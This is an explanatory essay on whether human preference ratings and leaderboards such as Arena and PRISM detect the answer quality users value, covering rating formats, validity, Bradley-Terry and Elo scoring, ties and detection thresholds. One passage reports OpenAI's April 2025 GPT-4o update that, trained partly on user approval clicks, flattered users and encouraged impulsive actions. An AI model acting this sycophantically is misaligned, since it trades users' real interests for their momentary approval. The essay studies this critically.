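# Do human preference ratings of AI model outputs detect the quality differences users value?

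## What preference ratings are and what they are asked to show

A preference rating is a person's judgement of an AI model's output, usually text. The person either chooses between two responses to the same prompt or gives each response a score. AI companies and researchers collect these ratings in large numbers because many of the things people ask language models for, such as a letter of apology or a travel plan, have no answer key that a computer could check them against. They hope the ratings will show which responses, and so which models, are better for users.

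Suppose a home baker has a cake recipe for a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, owns only a 9-inch round one, and asks two models whether the batter will fit. Response A is several paragraphs long, with headings, a bulleted list of baking tips and a confident claim that the two pans are the same size. Response B is two plain sentences advising the baker to use two batches because the round pan holds only a little over half as much. Response B is right, since the rectangular pan has a base of 117 square inches and the round one about 64. A rater who skims the two answers may still choose A.

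Votes like this occur. Surge AI reported that a voter on Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models, chose an answer that treated these two pans as equivalent over one that correctly gave their difference in volume. Surge AI sells human ratings and runs a competing leaderboard, so it had an interest in finding bad votes, and one vote doesn't show how common they are. But LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, had raised much the same problem. LMSYS (2024) described two hypothetical models, one accurate but terse, the other weak on substance but fluent and well formatted, and concluded that which is better depends on whether one means substance or style.

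### Four conditions

A choice between responses A and B shows quality that users value only if four conditions hold. The responses must differ in some way that matters, the rater must notice the difference, the difference must affect the rater's judgement, and users must give it about as much weight as the rater does. If any condition fails, the rater still casts a vote or enters a number, but the failure can't be detected from that rating alone.

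If both models had worked out the pan sizes correctly, a vote between them could reflect only some other difference, such as length, layout or tone. Both answers are often correct when a question is easy, and more questions are easy for a stronger model.

Researchers can test whether raters notice errors by planting some. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual answers from the same model and inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one answer of each pair. Three annotators judged all the pairs. They declared a tie 18% of the time and chose the unaltered answer in 76.83% of the remaining cases, or roughly 63% of all judgements. The figures don't show how often in the other judgements annotators missed the error and how often they saw it but liked the response anyway.

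The weight a rater gives to an error depends partly on instructions. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators who had first checked responses against a list of error types gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of annotators who had not seen the list. Instructions vary in detail. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset for training models, had written guidelines to rate correct answers higher, search the internet when unsure, and prefer better formatting where the prompt asked for no particular format. Arena asks voters on its *How It Works* page only to decide which answer "best fits your needs".

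The baker cares about the pan because the batter will overflow if it is too small, while a paid rater who will never bake the cake loses nothing by overlooking the problem. Users also differ from one another. A professional who already knows the pan sizes might get more from the baking tips. The same user may also like an answer when reading it but dislike it an hour later. A claim that ratings reflect what users value therefore needs to specify which users, and when they judge the answer.

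### Formats and raters

The most common format is the pairwise comparison, in which the rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. Some versions force a choice, while others add a tie option, a button for rejecting both responses, or degrees of preference. NVIDIA, for instance, offers a comparison tool with five options from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with a tie in the middle, and lets annotators mark both outputs as bad or skip the match. Pairwise comparison is attractive because raters don't need to share a scale. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose it because they saw no practical way to give many thousands of strangers a consistent grading rubric.

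Scores on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 100 record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. A simple choice would not distinguish a rater who gives response B 90 and response A 85 from one who gives them 90 and 10, although the first preference is mild and the second is strong. An analyst can also turn scores into a ranking, but cannot recover the scores from a ranking. Scores are noisier, though, because one person's 70 may be another's 50, and the same person may use the scale differently from one day to the next.

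A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is even cruder. Users give this two-point score to a single response, usually without seeing an alternative, and only when they choose to.

Some formats ask for a relative judgement (which of these is better?) and others for an absolute one (is this good enough?). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express this distinction in a formula. Let q_A and q_B be the quality of the two responses as the voter perceives it, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. Ignoring ties, the voter rejects both responses if max(q_A, q_B) < r, and otherwise picks the one with the higher q. A voter whose standard r rises will reject more pairs without necessarily changing her mind about which response is better. On Arena, Chen and colleagues found that voters became more likely to reject pairs of unchanged models between 2023 and 2024,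 while the ranking within those pairs stayed stable across the months of 2024.

Raters fall into four broad groups. Crowd workers are paid per task and need no knowledge of the subject. Experts judge responses in their own field. Volunteers, such as Arena's visitors, rate responses without pay. Users rate responses in passing while using a model to get something done. Raters' knowledge affects what they can notice. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compared the reasons experts and crowd workers gave for preferring one long answer to another. The crowd workers lacked domain knowledge and generally judged accuracy by checking whether supplied documents supported a statement, which covered only part of the answer. Experts could say that a claim was false, and they named completeness as the deciding factor about twice as often as crowd workers did.

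### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a judgement comes out the same when repeated. Validity is the degree to which it measures what people take it to measure, which here is quality that users value. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) quotes a shorter version from political science, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Its example of poor reliability is a height measurement that varies by several inches from one day to the next, perhaps because nobody decided whether shoes count. Researchers can repeat a preference rating by showing the same pair of outputs to the same rater again (test-retest reliability) or to other raters (inter-rater reliability).

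A rating can be highly reliable and still not valid. Imagine that a hundred people compare the two answers about the cake pan and 80 choose A, and that when the same hundred people compare them again a week later, the same 80 choose A. If the headings and confident tone won those votes, the result measures which answer makes the better impression, and a baker who follows the preferred answer will use the wrong pan. Ten thousand more votes would narrow the margin of error around 80% but wouldn't make the result a better measure of which answer helps the baker.

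Judgements that vary at random when repeated cannot measure quality. Survey researchers have long known that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. They call these answers "non-attitudes", and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the term to ratings of AI outputs. Such answers do not predict what people do and do not stay the same over time. The paper accepts that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Its concern is with contested questions, on which a rater may have no settled view.

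Validity is harder to check than reliability because there is no answer key, which is why people were asked in the first place. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should first define the concept they want to measure, and think the machine-learning field neglects this step. "Quality" could mean that the answer is true, that the reader understood it, or that the recipe it gave worked. Wallach and colleagues add that evidence of validity for one purpose does not carry over to another. The imagined 80 votes might be good evidence for a designer who wants to know which layout appeals to readers.

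Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, with evidence for it building up piece by piece. One kind of evidence is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena votes agree well with the judgements of expert raters. Agreement can mislead, though, if both measures share a flaw, as they would if voters and experts both skimmed the responses. Stronger evidence would come from consequences. Economists who survey people about what they would pay for something can compare the answers with what people really pay, and *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) adapts this test, among others, to language models. For a preference rating, the nearest equivalent to a payment is what the user does with the response and how that turns out, but a vote cast on first reading comes too early to record either.

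### Arena and PRISM

Much of the evidence on what raters reward comes from Arena and PRISM, which differ in almost every respect this section has described.

Arena opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt and receives responses from two models, whose names the site hides until after the vote. In the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, the visitor votes for one response, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and may continue the conversation before voting. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page updated in September 2026, describes the same basic sequence. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings, which the site computes as Bradley-Terry scores (numbers fitted so that the difference between two models' scores predicts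 which model wins). By January 2024 Arena had gathered about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

Arena's strength is that voters write their own prompts, so they may be users with real questions, though we don't know whether they are. Surge AI claims that hardly anyone visits to evaluate models and that most come for free access to them, but gives no figures. The published data help little. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) used a release of about 89,000 comparisons that did not identify the voters, so they had to treat each vote as if it came from a separate person.

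Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* over one month in late 2023. They paid 1,500 crowd workers, born in 75 countries, £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first stated their priorities by marking how strongly they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". They then held up to about six conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that earlier scores would not anchor later ones. Afterwards, participants rated how well their favourite had done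 on a list of attributes and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

Because every score is linked to a pseudonymous participant, researchers can compare what people said they wanted with what they then scored highly, which they cannot do with Arena's votes. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, so participants decided for themselves how much each quality mattered.

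PRISM's participants all speak English, and the sample leans towards White, Western and educated people. The prompts lean towards opinion and controversy, where a plain factual error like the one about the pan is less likely to decide which response people prefer. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer so that length would not distort the scores. The models followed this instruction only loosely. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a median of 57 words in the 29,347 opening responses they analysed. Even so, no participant had to choose between two sentences and two pages. The models date from 2023, so the dataset is better evidence of how people judge than of how good current models are.

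### What the ratings decide

The most visible use of preference ratings is the leaderboard. Companies and individuals consult rankings such as Arena's when they choose a model, and developers cite them when they announce one. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears. This minimum makes the rankings more reliable, but collecting more votes doesn't correct a bias that voters share. If voters reward layout over accuracy, a buyer who needs correct answers can pick the wrong product. When a company tracks absolute ratings over time, rising standards among raters, which Chen and colleagues found on Arena, can also make an unchanged model appear to get worse.

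A rating error does more damage in training, because it changes the model. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model to produce responses with higher predicted ratings. If raters overlooked the mistake about the pan because the answer had good headings, training will favour headings in the responses all later users get.

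Companies also use ratings to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which this went wrong. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, using training that included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to launch based on the users' response.

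The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28, three days after completing the rollout. The company's early assessment was that the click data had helped weaken the main training signal that had limited this behaviour, because users' feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It published no figures that would let outsiders test this explanation. The raters were users judging responses to their own prompts, so their own interests were at stake. Even so, their approval when they read the responses was a poor guide to whether the model was good for them.

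## How pairwise choices become scores

A vote records only that one person picked one response over another. A leaderboard has to give each model a score, and a reward model has to give one to each response. Both usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) note in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. The formula converts the gap between two scores into the share of votes each side is expected to win.

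### Noisy impressions

The underlying idea dates from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. In the cake pan example, the reader's impression of response A's quality varies around some average a, because the reader may be tired or may notice the headings before the arithmetic. The impression of response B varies around an average b. The reader picks whichever response seems better on that occasion, so the response with the lower average sometimes wins.

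Thurstone assumed that impressions follow a bell curve. In the simplest version of his model, the impressions of both responses have the same spread σ and vary independently. The difference between them then has an average of a − b and a spread of σ√2, and A wins whenever the difference is above zero:

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If a and b are equal, each response wins half the time. If a exceeds b by one σ, A wins about 76% of the time.

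Bradley and Terry used a logistic curve, which has nearly the same shape and is easier to compute:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

A gap of 0 gives a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1%, and a gap of 2 gives 88.1%. The formula doesn't include the spread σ because it expresses scores in units of the noise. Equivalently, the odds that A beats B are exp(a − b) to 1.

Thurstone modeled a judge comparing two things. A leaderboard applies the same mathematics to whole AI models, so its "noise" also includes differences between prompts, voters, and answers from the same model.

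### Fitting scores to votes

Analysts choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B. If the gap between their scores is 0, every vote has a probability of 0.5, and the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is −69.3. If the gap is 1, A's 60 wins become more probable, but B's 40 wins become less probable by a larger factor, and the logarithm falls to −71.3. The logarithm peaks at −67.3 when the gap is 0.405, where the formula gives A the observed 60% chance of winning a vote. For two models, the best gap is always the logarithm of the observed odds, here ln(60/40).

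With many models, a computer adjusts all the scores together until each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A model that wins half its votes against strong opponents therefore gets a higher score than one that wins half against weak opponents.

The votes determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves those differences, and therefore the predicted win rates, unchanged. Analysts therefore have to choose a reference point. Chiang and colleagues fix one model's score at 0, while others set the average to a round number. A score on its own doesn't measure how good a model is. If every model on a leaderboard improved by the same amount, the scores could stay the same.

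### Elo points

Most leaderboards convert the scores to the points that Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players. The documentation of Scorio, a software package for ranking models, gives the formula with 10 as its base and a divisor of 400:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings in points. Multiplying a Bradley-Terry score by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding a constant such as 1,000 converts it to points without changing the predicted win rates.

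| Gap in points | Gap in Bradley-Terry units | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 90.9% |

A gap of 10 points between neighbours on a leaderboard means that voters would choose the lower-rated model in 48.6% of votes.

Scores that look like Elo points sometimes use another scale. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), which ranks models on their ability to build interactive data dashboards, multiplies Bradley-Terry scores by 400 without dividing by ln 10, so a 100-point gap means a win rate of 56.2%. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil) also describes Arena's points as coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000, and calls this rescaling "purely cosmetic". However, a copy of Arena's earlier code on Hugging Face includes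 the factor of ln 10 in the regression, which produces ordinary Elo points.

Elo also designed a way of updating ratings after each game, and Arena used it at first. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser loses the same number, where E is the winner's expected win rate and K sets the size of the step. The result depends on the order of the votes. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000 with K = 32. If A wins the first vote and B the second, A ends at about 998.5 and B at about 1,001.5. If B wins first, the ratings are reversed, even though each model still has one win.

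In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues replaced this procedure with a Bradley-Terry fit to all the votes at once, and reported much more stable ratings. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the older method has one advantage. Its ratings never converge, so they can track changes in a model or in the people voting.

### One scale for three models

Suppose that voters choose A over B in 60% of votes and B over C in 60%, and that nobody has yet compared A with C. Each win rate corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding the score gaps multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or in 69.2% of votes. In points, two gaps of about 70.4 add up to about 141. Thurstone's formula predicts 69.4%, and it would take a very large number of votes to tell the two predictions apart. The formulas differ more for lopsided pairs. If both win rates were 90%,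 Bradley-Terry would predict that A beats C in 98.8% of votes, and Thurstone would predict 99.5%.

Suppose voters do compare A with C, and A wins only 55%. The order is still A, B, C, but A's lead over C is much smaller than a single scale implies. With 100 votes on each pair, chance would produce a discrepancy at least this large about 8% of the time. With 1,000 votes, it would be more than five standard errors, and chance would not plausibly explain it.

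Maximum likelihood would still return three scores. If each pair had the same number of votes, it would place A about 35 points above B, and B about 35 points above C. Those gaps imply win rates of 55% for A over B, 55% for B over C and 60% for A over C. Each differs from the observed rate by five percentage points, but readers could not see these errors on a leaderboard that showed only the scores.

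A result like this can occur even when everyone votes carefully. Voters may focus on accuracy when two responses look alike and on layout when they look different, so the quality that decides A against B may matter little in A against C. The prompts may also differ between pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using chess and tennis. Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis. One can infer that Tom would beat Ronald at chess, but not who would win at tennis.

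Pooling different voters can cause the same problem even if each voter fits the formula perfectly. If half the voters click at random, and the other half choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the pooled win rates are both 70%. The formula then predicts that A will beat C 84.5% of the time. The true figure is about 74.4%, because the random half still splits evenly between A and C.

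### Unequal sampling

If a single scale fitted perfectly, extra votes on one pair would make the estimate more precise without biasing it. When the scale doesn't fit, the scores also depend on how often each pair meets. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 55%, the gap between A and C is about 70 points if all pairs get equal votes, but close to 141 if A and C hardly ever meet.

Arena does not show all pairs of models equally often. According to Arena, public models typically have the same chance of appearing, but the site increases it for some, such as new models and those near the top. To estimate the scores that equal sampling would have produced, Chiang and colleagues divide the weight of each vote by the probability of showing that pair. A few votes on a rarely shown pair therefore count as much as many votes on a common one. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a similar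 scheme and acknowledges that it widens the confidence intervals.

No weighting can supply votes that nobody cast, so Arena goes too far in claiming that with this reweighting its scores "remain unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work at Cohere, a company with models on Arena, simulated how missing votes could affect a ranking. They invented four models with different strengths on two types of task. Model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on one type and 20% on the other. Over 2,000 comparisons, the mix shifted from the first type towards the second. Withdrawing D halfway through changed the final order of the models, because D missed most of the tasks on which it did well. The simulation shows that removing models can distort a ranking, but because the win rates were made up, it can't show how much this has happened on Arena.

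The formula also needs a chain of comparisons linking all the models. Singh and colleagues cite a 1957 proof that no unique, finite set of best scores exists if the models can be split into two groups that are never compared with each other, or if one group wins every vote against the other. If model A beats model B in all 20 of their votes and neither is compared with any other model, a gap of 500 points fits the votes well, but 1,000 fits better and 2,000 better still. Angelopoulos and colleagues add a penalty for large scores, which stops the gap from growing without limit. The size of the gap then depends partly on how heavy a penalty the analyst chose.

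Scores can also misrank models when some pairs are never compared directly. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave seven imaginary models known strengths between 1,000 and 1,450 points and generated 2,000 comparisons. The fitted scores recovered the true order when any two models could be compared, but put the four weakest in the wrong order when only some pairings were allowed.

### Cycles

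Pairwise votes sometimes don't produce a consistent ranking. Suppose each pair of models gets the same number of votes, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the vote. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, as if voters had no preference.

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each member's ranking is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three models A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they disagree because they want different things from a response, there is no single best model for the group.

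The evidence that real ratings can form cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, comes mainly from machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) cites analyses from 2011 and 2012 and reports that people's pairwise rankings of translation systems often failed to produce a consistent order, but it doesn't give a figure for how often. Some of the inconsistency may have been chance, since head-to-head results among three equally good systems form a cycle one time in four. Cycles are evidence against a single scale only if they persist as more votes are collected.

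### Ties

The Bradley-Terry formula does not account for ties, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as a notable portion of human comparisons. Analysts can drop ties or count each as half a win for both models, as the ranking package Evalica does by default. The copy of Arena's earlier code does the equivalent by entering every vote twice and turning each tie into one win for each model. It also treats "both are bad" as a tie, so a tie between two excellent answers has the same effect on the scores as one between two useless answers.

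A third approach, which P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper's 1967 model follows, is to assume that voters declare a tie when the difference between their impressions falls below some threshold η:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b − η)))

Swapping a and b in the formula gives the chance that B beats A, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The analyst estimates η along with the scores.

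The treatment of ties affects the gap between two models' scores. Suppose that out of 100 votes, model A wins 40, model B wins 20 and 40 are ties. If the analyst drops the ties, A has two-thirds of the remaining votes and leads by 120 points. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, A has 60% and leads by 70 points. Under the threshold model, A leads by 85 points.

None of these methods shows why voters declared a tie. They might have found the answers equally good, or the question might have been so easy that any model would have got it right. The tie rate also depends on who votes and how. In Wang and Deng's study, six people with experience of dashboard design compared pairs of dashboards and chose "tie" in only 8 of 300 judgements.

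### Whether the formula matters

Wang and Deng checked whether their ranking depended on the formula. They compared dashboards from seven models, plus a set made by people, on 120 tasks. They ranked these eight entries by Bradley-Terry scores, by Frederick Mosteller's 1951 version of Thurstone's model, and by the average share of comparisons won. All three methods gave the same order.

The match between Bradley-Terry and the average win rate was largely to be expected, because nearly all the entries met one another equally often. Eight entries form 28 pairs, so 120 tasks allow 3,360 comparisons, and Wang and Deng had usable results for 3,325 of them. If every pair meets exactly equally often, the two methods must give the same order, because both then depend only on total wins. On Arena, where some models meet stronger opponents than others, they could easily give different orders.

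The preferences also came from an automated judge. Wang and Deng had trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 79.8% of 99 test pairs. Agreement was 92.3% where all three annotators had chosen the same answer and 66.0% where they had split two to one. A single judge applying much the same standard every time may well produce more orderly results than thousands of different people. The check is good evidence that swapping one curve for another matters little, but it is almost no evidence about whether human votes fit a single scale.

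### How precise a score is

For a single pair, one can work out the uncertainty by hand. If A's true win rate is p, the share of wins in n independent votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The score gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), and a small change in p changes the gap by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the gap = 1 / √(n p(1 − p))

For an evenly matched pair, p is 0.5 and the standard error is 2/√n, or about 347/√n points. With 1,000 votes that is 11 points, so the 95% interval extends about 22 points either side. With 100 votes it extends 68 points, and with 10,000 about 7. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes, so it takes many votes to establish a small difference.

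Each vote is less informative when one model usually wins. If A wins 90% of the time, the standard error rises to 579/√n points because most votes are predictable. Chiang and colleagues therefore concentrated votes on closely matched models.

A model on a leaderboard is compared with many opponents. If they are all about as strong as the model and their own scores are well established, the same formula holds, with n as the model's total number of votes. A model that Arena lists after the minimum of 1,000 votes will therefore have an interval of at least about ±22 points, before any widening from reweighting.

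Singh and colleagues encountered this uncertainty when they entered the same model on Arena twice under different names in March 2025. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with an interval of roughly 20 points either side, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the scores lay within a reasonable confidence interval. The arithmetic supports this, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 15 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But readers could therefore learn very little from the order of those six entries. A developer who could enter a model twice and publish only the better score would gain about 6 points on average by luck.

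Arena now reports a range of possible ranks beside each model's position. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above its lower end. Suppose three models have intervals of 1490–1510, 1480–1500 and 1465–1475. Either of the top two could be first or second, while the third can only be third. The rule is cautious because two scores with intervals of ±22 points overlap until they are 44 points apart, but a gap of about 31 points is enough to distinguish them at the 95% level if their errors are independent.

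These intervals account only for random variation in which votes were collected. They are too narrow if the votes are not independent, for example because one person cast hundreds of them. Comparisons on the same task are related in a similar way, so Wang and Deng resampled whole tasks. The intervals also don't show how much a ranking depends on a few votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the top model in a set of 57,477 votes by removing five.

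### What a gap means

A score gap measures how consistently voters choose one model's responses over another's, not how much better those responses are. Suppose two answers to the baker are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, which the baker would hardly care about. If 95% of voters pick the clean version, the gap is over 500 points. If another pair differs on whether the batter will fit, which matters far more to the baker, and only 60% of voters pick the correct answer, the gap is 70 points.

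The same score gap can also come from different patterns of votes. A model might win 60% of votes because its answers are slightly better on every kind of prompt, or because it wins every vote on a fifth of prompts and half the votes on the rest. In the second case, a user whose prompts all fall within that fifth would see a much larger improvement over the other model than the score indicates, and users with no such prompts would see none.

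The gap between two models' scores depends on the voters as well as the models. The formula measures scores in units of noise in the voters' choices, so halving the noise doubles the gap. If voters were careful enough to halve it, a 70-point lead would grow to about 140 points with no change in either model. It is therefore risky to compare gaps across leaderboards, or across subjects on the same leaderboard. A larger gap in mathematics than in creative writing could mean that the models differ more in mathematics, or just that voters agree more about it.

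Analysts can add terms to the formula to estimate how much of a score gap comes from response length or formatting, and LMArena's published ranking code includes such terms. The adjusted score still measures how consistently people choose one model's responses over another's.

### Comparison with rating scales

Unlike a pairwise score, a 5 on a scale of 1 to 5 is supposed to mean "very good" whatever the competition. But raters use the numbers differently, so average ratings can put models in the wrong order. If a generous rater sees more of model B's answers and a strict rater sees more of model A's, B may have the higher average even if both raters think A is better. In a pairwise comparison, the same person judges both responses, so generosity cancels out. It also cancels out if each rater scores both models and the analyst compares only scores from the same rater, as PRISM's design allows.

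The steps between ratings may also differ in size. Going from 2 to 3 may turn a useless recipe into a usable one, while going from 4 to 5 only improves the wording. Suppose model A gets two 4s, and model B gets a 3 and a 5. Both average 4, but averaging assumes that the steps are equal. If the step from 3 to 4 matters more to users than the step from 4 to 5, A is better. Analysts can avoid assuming equal steps by treating the ratings as ordered categories and estimating where the boundaries lie, much as the threshold model does for ties.

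Wang and Deng add that a rating would have to mean the same thing across easy and hard tasks, and across designs that are good in different ways. They argue that written criteria help but cannot settle how much each quality should count. A pairwise choice doesn't require a number that means the same thing across tasks, but the voter still has to weigh qualities such as accuracy and layout against each other, and the vote does not record how they did so.

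Pairwise scores don't measure whether a response is good enough. Wang and Deng also tested whether each dashboard loaded properly in a browser. The top-ranked model's dashboards did so on 85.8% of tasks, so about one in seven failed. The rate was 74.2% for the model in third place, counting the human-made dashboards as an entry, and 84.2% for the model in last place. Someone choosing a tool for daily work would want to know these rates but could not learn them from the ranking.

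## How large a difference must be before raters detect it

More votes make a win rate more precise, but votes can only reflect differences that raters notice. Suppose several versions of the answer to the baker overstate how much the round pan holds, which is actually about 55% of what the rectangular pan holds. Few readers would question a claim of 60%, more would question 80%, and almost everyone would question 150%, since the round pan is plainly smaller. Psychologists use the terms "just noticeable difference" and "detection threshold" for the smallest difference that people notice at an agreed rate.

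### The detection curve

To find a threshold, researchers show people many pairs that differ by known amounts and plot the share of correct choices against the size of the difference. When people must pick one of two, the curve rises gradually from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, towards 100%. Because the rise is gradual, researchers define the threshold as the difference at which people reach a chosen accuracy, commonly 75%, which is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

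Researchers often express the size of a difference as d', the gap between two average impressions divided by their spread. In Thurstone's formula, the share of correct choices is Φ(d'/√2), so 75% correct choices requires a d' of about 0.95. On a leaderboard, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 Elo points. Most gaps people discuss are far smaller. Moondra and colleagues noted that in early May 2026 only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena, which implies a win rate of 57% for the first over the fiftieth and a d' of about 0.25.

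The same kind of curve appears in ratings of AI outputs. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (2026) collected 970 comparisons from 19 people of pictures in which models had tried to turn a light on or off. The researchers sorted the pairs by the gap between the two pictures' scores on automatic error measures. On one measure, for the turn-off task, people preferred the lower-error picture 48.5% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 81.8% of the time in the quarter with the largest. The error measure makes mistakes too, so the 48.5% figure doesn't prove that people saw no difference between the pictures in the smallest-gap pairs.

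### Estimating a threshold

A staircase procedure takes fewer trials than testing every size of difference because it adjusts the difficulty to each person's answers. *Application of Just-Noticeable Difference in Quality as Environment Suitability Test* (Naderi and Möller, 2020) used one for recorded speech. Listeners heard two versions of a clip, one with very little background noise (a speech-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels) and one with more (35 decibels at the start). They chose the better one or answered that they could not detect a difference.

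The gap narrowed by one decibel after two correct answers in a row and widened by one decibel after any wrong answer. If a listener is right with probability p, two correct answers have probability p², so the gap stays near the level where p² is one half, which makes p about 70.7%. The test stopped after seven changes of direction or 45 trials, and the threshold was the average gap at the last six changes.

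Among the 19 listeners in the final analysis, the average threshold was 9.9 decibels in a silent room and 11.3 with simulated street noise. It was 12.4 with loudspeakers and 9.3 with the listeners' own headphones. A threshold therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the material. Similarly, someone who reads two long answers on a phone may well miss errors that they would notice at a desk.

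Naderi and Möller then used the idea to screen crowd workers, who had to judge four pairs of clips before rating others. When the clips in each pair differed by 6 decibels, ratings from workers who got at least three pairs right had a correlation of 0.98 with laboratory ratings, compared with 0.92 for workers who did not. That improvement was significant only at the 10% level. A similar screen for text could use pairs with planted errors of known size.

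Researchers can't make a text worse in equal steps, so they usually estimate thresholds from existing differences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, did this for how positive a word or phrase sounds. They showed annotators four terms at a time and asked for the most positive and the most negative. A term's score, from −1 to 1, was the share of times annotators picked it as most positive minus the share as most negative. "Favor" scored 0.653 and "did not harm" scored 0.194.

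They then plotted the difference in score between two terms against the share of annotations that placed the higher-scoring term above the other. They set the threshold at a difference of 0.069, where they could be 99.9% confident that this share was above 50%. For comparison, putting a negator such as "not" before a positive word lowered its score by 0.926 on average.

This threshold marks the smallest difference at which analysts can tell that people do better than chance, even if only slightly, so it does not mean the same thing as a 75% point. If Kiritchenko and Mohammad had hired ten times as many annotators, the confidence bound would have been tighter and the threshold smaller, even if the annotators were no more perceptive. The scores also came from the same annotations as the agreement figures, so the two match more closely than they would with fresh annotators.

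### What a 50% win rate can mean

Suppose raters compare the two-sentence answer about the pans with a longer one that is also correct and adds a table of common pan sizes, and each gets 50% of the votes. The raters may have had no preference and chosen at random. Or half of them may have wanted a quick answer and chosen the short one 90% of the time, while the other half wanted the table and chose the long one 90% of the time. Both cases produce the same totals, so a company that took the result to mean "no difference" could withdraw an answer that half its users strongly prefer.

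*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) shows how this problem can affect a whole ranking. It constructs two hypothetical populations whose votes on six models produce the same win rate for every pair, and so the same Bradley-Terry ranking. In one population, 40% of people dislike all of the top three models.

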